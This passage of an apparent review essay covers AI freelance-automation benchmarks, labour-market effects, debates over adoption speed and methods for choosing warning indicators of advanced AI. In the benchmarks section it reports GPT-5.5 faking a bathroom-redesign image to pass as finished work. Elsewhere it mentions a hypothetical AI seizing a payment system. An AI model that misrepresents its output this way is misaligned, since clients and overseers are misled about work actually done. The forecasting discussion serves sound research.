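The criticism of the design is sound, but the small effects are weak evidence for it. Even if the test had measured ability perfectly, Goldman's curve would predict years of little or no measured gain afterwards. Five months is too short to tell whether GDPval measured the wrong thing or companies had not yet reorganised.

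Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses 240 longer projects that clients had paid freelancers to do on Upwork, an online marketplace. They include animation, architecture, audio and data analysis, and on average took 28.9 hours and cost $633. For each project, three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The index leaves out work that involves dealing directly with clients.

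The best automation rate was 2.5% when the index came out. Less than a year later it had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In Scale Labs' latest ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 21.25%, or 51 of the 240 projects, one project more than GPT-6 Astra.

Better test conditions account for part of this rise. Brand and Burnham note that the first models had only an hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed, while later models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise their work. Newer models still did far better than older ones. When both had the improved set-up, Fable 5 scored almost twice as much as Opus 4.8, though Fable 5 had a larger budget.

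Checking this work takes a lot of human effort. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D model to see how crude it was. Unlike in METR's software tasks, projects in the index that took people longer were no harder for AI, and AI still could not do some short jobs, such as transcribing music. METR's time horizons are therefore a poor guide to freelance work in general.

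Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October 2026 the best models met 65% of the marking criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A month later, none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Work that meets 65% of the criteria could save a colleague hours or no time at all, depending on how long it takes to find and fix the problems.

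### Jobs and pay in 2026

AI affected freelancers on Upwork well before it could complete many of their projects. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 of them from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). A freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together became 7.8% less useful for predicting who would be hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. One plausible reason is that AI lets cheaper freelancers produce acceptable work. Translators' relative pay also fell before machines could translate as well as they did.

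Some of the effect was positive. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from demand for AI, and growth in these projects may not help the people who lost other work.

The evidence on young workers is mixed. Lichtenberg reports that employment is shrinking by more than 4% a year among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, although the labour market as a whole looks calm. The figure comes from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the research arm of the payroll company ADP, who track 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. But American law graduates are finding jobs at close to the record rate, and radiology offered a record number of training places in 2025, even though both professions use AI heavily. Exposure to AI is therefore a poor guide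 to how young people fare in a particular profession, and employers may have cut junior hiring for other reasons too.

Companies attributed more than 100,000 American job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. The count could be too high because it depends on the reasons companies give, and AI may sound better to investors than weak sales. It also misses jobs that companies never advertised, which could make it too low.

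### Could capable agents speed up adoption?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect adoption to be slow however capable AI becomes. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of products, and the spread of those products through the economy. They expect the spread to take decades, arguing that it is limited by how fast people, organisations and institutions can change. Safety requirements slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. They are also wary of measuring adoption by the number of users, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as much as someone who works with it all day.

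Other people expect companies to adopt capable agents faster than earlier tools. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI that could do a remote employee's job might read a company's documents, learn its procedures and plan the reorganisation itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that such a "drop-in remote worker" would be much easier to adopt than earlier tools. If he is right, the slow adoption of tools that need people to work around their limits is weak evidence about how quickly companies will adopt such agents.

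This second view requires agents that can handle untidy work. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that they pay a "messiness tax", which may divide the length of the tasks they can manage by a constant without slowing the growth in that length. If real work makes the time horizon k times shorter, the resulting delay is:

delay = doubling time × log₂(k)

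In February 2026, Epoch AI reported that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures but were growing at about the same rate, doubling every six months. If that growth continued, these horizons would lag the headline figures by between 6 × log₂(40) ≈ 32 months and 6 × log₂(100) ≈ 40 months. This estimate does not include the time companies would then take to hand work over to agents.

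Driving is the strongest evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Driverless taxis have been open to the public for six years, but they still account for less than 0.01% of American driving. Radiology and law also support their view, since AI spread there as an assistant while doctors and lawyers remained responsible. Resistance from staff could slow adoption further. Lichtenberg cites a survey in which more than 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand. However, WalkMe, the company behind the survey, has a commercial interest in adoption.

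People took up AI quickly in chatbots, programming and mathematics, where they could start using a helpful tool on their own. Generative AI reached almost 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Mathematicians took up AI within months. These cases don't show that organisations can change as quickly, because a mathematician can start using AI without redesigning a department.

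AI's abilities have also improved less suddenly than the argument about drop-in workers might suggest. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI mostly improved continuously across many tasks at once, with little evidence of abrupt jumps in a few. Companies can therefore hand over work gradually, which could make adoption smoother without making it slow.

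No case yet tests whether agents can speed up reorganisation, because none of the models Epoch AI tried could do its staff's work to the required standard. Better agents would do little to shorten the time it takes to build five million cars, and they could not by themselves change who may sign a court filing. They could shorten delays much more in companies whose work is already digital, where the long delay with electric motors is a weaker guide to how long change will take.

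## How to choose warning indicators

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no signpost would serve as a shared warning of human-level AI. If he is right, better signposts can't create the moment many people want from them, when everyone agrees it is time to act.

### The fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students completed a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing. Yudkowsky argued that people in a group fear looking foolish and take one another's calm as reassurance. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, since most alarms are false, but everyone knows that the others have heard it, so nobody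 is embarrassed to leave.

Yudkowsky argued that AI would produce many warning signs, but that none short of human-level AI itwould settle whether it was close. Inventions can look distant even to the people about to make them. Two years before he helped to achieve powered flight, Wilbur Wright said it was 50 years away. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible three years before he oversaw one. People outside the leading project know even less. And when a machine reaches a milestone, they can always conclude that the task was easier than it looked, as many did with chess. Yudkowsky therefore advised starting work on AI safety at once.

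Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey of researchers, replied in 2021 that real fire alarms do more than remove embarrassment and that people act on many serious risks without anything like an alarm. Others pointed out that schools drill children to obey alarms. A fairly arbitrary AI milestone might also work if institutions practised responding to it.

Events since 2017 mostly support Yudkowsky's claim that people would not agree. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed professional exams, outgrown tests meant to last for years and reached consumers very quickly, but that none of these milestones changed policy dramatically. The embarrassment has also persisted. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. A doctoral student told them that academics who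 talk about AI rapidly improving itself risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Researchers at the leading companies, however, discussed it freely.

But opinion has changed a lot without an alarm. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Of the 25 researchers in the interview study, 20 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They may be more worried than most researchers, since 182 people were invited and those who accepted probably cared about the subject.

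Disagreement continues partly because different events persuade different people. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought AI sceptics and worried experts together to find out what would change their minds. The sceptics mostly named lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm, while the worried experts mostly named developments in alignment, the effort to make AI reliably do what people intend.

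Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong against waiting for a consensus, but much weaker against using indicators. A government or company can act on an indicator even if nobody else is alarmed. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss, it is worth taking once the chance of that loss exceeds 2%.

### Mapping what depends on what

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes finding signposts in three steps. The first is to ask experts what is missing from today's systems. Machine learning researchers have no special knowledge of the route to human-level AI, so it is better to ask them where the methods they use every day fall short. Psychologists can say which human abilities machines lack. Each shortcoming then becomes a milestone.

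Next, the experts draw a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. Finally, they look for milestones with many outgoing arrows and for bottlenecks on the only route to something important. Reaching one of these makes several other advances more likely.

For example, someone worried about election manipulation could ask the managers of online political campaigns what limits them. The managers might answer that voters stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language experts could then work out which skills a more convincing bot would need. If many of those skills depended on recognising emotion in text, regulators would watch research on emotion recognition.

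Cremer and Whittlestone also drew a map for human-level AI, based on interviews with 25 experts. It gave them three candidates to watch:

- representing the parts of a situation separately, so that a system can recombine them
- storing and reusing memories flexibly
- reasoning about things that nobody can see directly, such as another person's intentions

Researchers who mapped AI capabilities expected the ability to represent parts separately to underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning and other skills. Language models now write fluent prose and prove major theorems, but nobody can say whether or when they learned to represent parts separately, because the researchers' description of that ability didn't include a test for it. Without a test, the map could have given no warning even if it was entirely correct.

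The method also assumes that experts can work out the order in which abilities will arrive, but AI has often surprised them, as it did with Etzioni's list. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge this uncertainty and suggest watching too many milestones rather than too few. They also note that one advance might lead to the next so quickly that nobody has time to prepare.

### How far would an event move the forecast?

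McCaslin and colleagues quantified the same idea with a method they call conditional trees. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) for about an hour each. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events before then that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate.

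The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with written resolution criteria. Eight forecasters estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if that event happened. They spent about a minute on each question at first, then about 20 minutes on each of the most promising ones.

The results give each question a value of information, which is the amount of uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. For a target with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is:

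H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. If an event has probability q, and the target's probability would become p₁ if the event happened and p₀ if it did not, then:

value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

Suppose a forecaster gives some target a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, an uncertainty of 0.722 bits. There is a 40% chance that AI will soon complete week-long office projects reliably. If it does, the forecast will rise to 35%, and if it doesn't, the forecast will fall to 10%:

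0.722 − [0.4 × 0.934 + 0.6 × 0.469] ≈ 0.067 bits

That is about 9% of the original uncertainty. The table compares this event with two more dramatic ones, using invented figures.

| Event | Chance of it happening | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if not | Likelihood ratio | Uncertainty removed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably completes week-long office projects | 40% | 35% | 10% | 2.2 | 9% |
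| AI wins a famous strategy tournament | 50% | 21% | 19% | 1.06 | 0.06% |
| AI seizes control of a country's payment system | 0.1% | 90% | 19.9% | 36 | 0.2% |

The tournament would make headlines but barely change the forecast. The seizure would change it enormously and has by far the highest likelihood ratio, but it is so unlikely that someone watching only for it would almost certainly learn nothing. A low score is a reason not to rely on an event for warning, but the event should still be taken into account if it happens.

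By this measure, the interview questions about events up to 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites. The highest-scoring question overall asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It removed 6.3% of the maximum possible uncertainty, compared with 0.27% for a well-known bet on the Turing test.

Sceptical forecasters and worried experts ranked the same event first among those up to 2030: AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or jobs. This is the closest the study came to finding a warning sign shared by both groups, though one respondent's very high rating raised its score. The event would itself be a disaster, so it would come too late to warn of the first serious harm.

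The forecasters were guessing how they would react to events that might be decades away. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measured actual reactions in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Eight AI models were given 293 market questions and asked to name, for each one, an event that would be settled within a particular 30-day period and bear on the answer. The study then compared the average market price in the 24 hours before and after each event. The three best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. More capable models did better, so newer ones may have improved, but finding informative events was evidently hard even over a few weeks.

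The value of information also doesn't account for timing. An event can remove a lot of uncertainty only a week before the target arrives, when it is too late to act.

### Watching real work

Because tests can mislead, Steve Newman suggests in Second Thoughts watching how AI is used in real tasks with money at stake. One example is whether businesses let AI decide on refunds while talking to angry customers. A company would be foolish to allow this if customers could easily trick the AI into giving refunds, so if many companies allowed it, their AI would probably be hard to fool.

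His proposals have a flaw that he calls self-pollution. Suppose a software project has 1,000 unsolved problems and AI can fix 300. After it fixes them, its success rate on the remaining 700 is zero. A better model might fix 200 of those, and then the rate would return to zero. AI could improve for years while the indicator stayed flat. Counting the share of solved problems that AI fixed avoids this, but it measures what AI has already done. Testing models on a frozen set of old problems also works until the answers get into their training data.

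Newman found that only two of his milestones met all his criteria: doing laundry in an unfamiliar house and excelling at the Putnam mathematics competition. Although the Putnam is a contest rather than paid work, AI's performance in competition mathematics was a useful early sign of what it would do with open problems.

Economic indicators also tend to arrive late, because the law and slow reorganisation delay adoption, so they are a poor early warning that AI is dangerous.

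### Lead time and response time

Noticing a signpost and responding to it both take time, so a warning is early enough only if:

lead time − time taken to notice > response time

Suppose a mathematics journal had wanted to be ready for AI proofs of famous problems and needed 18 months to prepare: 3 to agree on a policy, 12 to build a system for checking proofs and 3 to test it. AI reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad 22 months before it disproved the unit distance conjecture, so a journal that started preparing then would have been ready 4 months early. AI reached gold-medal standard only 10 months before the disproof, so a journal that waited for gold would have been ready 8 months late. If DeepMind had kept its silver result secret for 6 months, a journal that started when the result was announced would have been ready 2 months late.

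Nobody knew these lead times in advance, so planners should compare their response time with the shortest plausible lead time, not the average. If no signpost comes early enough, the remaining option is to shorten the response by doing the slow parts now.

Sarma and colleagues recommend adjusting government help for workers to observed job losses and wages, which are easier to measure than future capabilities. But they point out that setting up better unemployment insurance, retraining and portable benefits takes years of legislation and administration. A government therefore has to start building these programs before it has evidence of job losses or wage changes, though it can wait for that evidence before spending most of the money.

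### Trip wires and precommitment

In a review that language models mostly drafted under human direction, Sarma and colleagues advise against using indicators as trip wires that set off a response automatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They prefer to use indicators as prompts for planners to reassess their assumptions. For example, if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or automated more than half of AI research, planners would have to revise any assumption that human-level AI is far away.

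Policy hardly changed when AI passed famous milestones, but nobody had tied a response to those milestones. When GPT-4 passed the bar exam, for example, no law or company policy required anyone to respond. This history is the main historical evidence cited against trip wires, but we can learn little from it about whether they work.

The best reason to set a threshold in advance is that people judge it more fairly before they have something to lose. Once a model is ready to sell, its developer has a strong incentive to decide that the threshold was badly drawn. A former researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that fixed limits were "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Outsiders can also check whether a company kept a clear promise, but they can hardly check whether it reassessed the situation properly.

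Other interviewees disliked such limits. One said that AI might pass a limit without causing harm, so stopping there would sacrifice real benefits. A forecasting researcher said that a more precise limit is easier to enforce but usually less closely tied to the danger it represents. A benchmark score, for example, is precise, but a high score is not itself harmful.

One way to combine the two approaches is to match each commitment to the harm a false alarm would cause. Crossing a threshold could automatically require a company to tell the regulator and admit outside testers, since neither step does much harm if the alarm is false. A long halt to development would do far more, so it makes sense to leave that decision to people who have seen the test results. Companies' own thresholds already work partly like this, but the companies can rewrite them.

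### What AI researchers would watch

Field and colleagues asked their interviewees which milestones would show that AI was about to accelerate its own development. Coding ability came up most often, in eight interviews. The table lists some of the more specific answers and whether people outside the AI companies could check them.

| Milestone | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Writing 10,000 lines of code with no errors | Yes, if they can use the model |
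| Completing research projects that take people 40 hours | Yes, but long tests are expensive |
| Training a 7-billion-parameter language model with very little human help | Yes, with enough computing power |
| Judging research ideas in a field it has not studied | Yes |
| Inventing a better training method and showing that it works on a large model | Only if the company publishes it |
| Making AI researchers ten times as productive | Only with company data |
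| Achieving things in ways that people cannot understand | Partly |
| Companies keeping their most advanced systems for internal use | Rarely |

One company researcher planned to follow METR's time horizons, which seemed to be doubling every four months. At that rate, reaching 40 hours might take five more doublings, or 20 months. About half a year later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already so uncertain that the model might have passed 40 hours. Anyone who relies on an indicator should check that the test can still give a reliable measurement at the level that matters.

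The interviewees often distinguished between running experiments and choosing which ones were worth running, and many expected choosing to be harder for AI. A test of how well models judge research ideas is therefore probably more informative than another coding test. Models still did worse than experienced researchers on one such test in 2026.

### How indicators fail

A test score can rise more than the underlying ability when developers train for the test or its answers leak into the training data. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years. They recommend keeping some questions secret, replacing others every month and generating new ones at the time of the test. These steps reduce cheating, but a secret test can still measure the wrong ability.

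To avoid vague criteria, McCaslin and colleagues had their question writers draft several versions of each question. The writers then imagined cases that would meet the criteria although nothing important had happened, and important events that would fail to meet them. "AI shuts people out of society" became a list of specific conditions, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Such figures are somewhat arbitrary, but they make it much harder to dispute afterwards whether the criteria were met.

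People may also redefine a milestone once AI is close to it, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated research. Sometimes the new definition is better. The safeguard is to keep scoring AI against the old definition as well, and to let someone other than the developer decide whether AI has met either one.

Choosing good indicators doesn't help if nobody outside a company knows what its best model can do. According to the abstract of the interview study, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. The detailed results are less one-sided. Of the 20 people with a clear view, about ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release and six said it would depend on circumstances.

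Companies have good commercial reasons for secrecy. A model that speeds up research would also help competitors, and serving customers takes computing power that the company could use for its own experiments. One interviewee expected companies to train a large model, keep it private and sell smaller ones trained to imitate it. Public benchmarks would then measure the smaller models and make progress look slower than it was. But companies also need revenue and investors, which encourages them to release what they have or at least boast about it. By 2026, Anthropic had a stronger model that it did not plan to release, according to Axios.

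Outsiders need access to models before release and regular reports on how much research AI does inside the companies, because a better benchmark can't solve this problem. Interviewees who disliked fixed limits often preferred this kind of transparency. Reporting also has to cover models that a company never intends to sell, since these could include the most important ones.

### A mixed set

No single indicator is early, precise and hard to dispute. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) suggests tracking research breakthroughs, new products, AI use across the economy and financial markets. Markets are noisy and prone to bubbles, but their prices reflect what investors expect. If investors expected human-level AI soon, they would put more money into AI companies, and interest rates might rise in anticipation of faster growth.

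The set below adds indicators from inside AI companies and separates them by purpose.

| Indicator | When it tends to arrive | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, computing power and market prices | Years ahead, but says little about what AI will do | Deciding how much to spend on slow preparations, such as training expert evaluators |
| Secret tests of dangerous skills | Before release, if testers have access | Starting security measures and outside review |
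| AI's share of research inside AI companies | Possibly months before public models improve | Detecting an acceleration that outsiders would otherwise miss |
| Success at complete paid projects | Often before most companies have changed how they work | Working out which occupations to prepare for |
| Pay, hiring and productivity | Late | Deciding when and where to help workers, and checking the earlier indicators |
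| Serious accidents and misuse | After some harm has occurred | Emergency action and correcting safeguards |

Early indicators will cause more false alarms, so they should mostly lead to actions that are cheap or useful anyway. Sarma and colleagues give the example of skilled government evaluators, who are worth having whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Late indicators justify larger and more targeted spending because there is less doubt about what is happening.

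Several indicators are worth more than one only if they provide separate evidence. If the initial chance that a target is near is again 20%, the odds are 0.25. Two independent indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the odds to 0.25 × 3 × 3 = 2.25, a probability of 69%. But if the second always follows from the first, it adds nothing, and the probability stays at the 43% given by the first alone. Five coding benchmarks on which scores rise together because of the same new model are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. A coding benchmark, a company's research records and a change in programmers' pay can be wrong for different reasons, so agreement among them is much stronger evidence.
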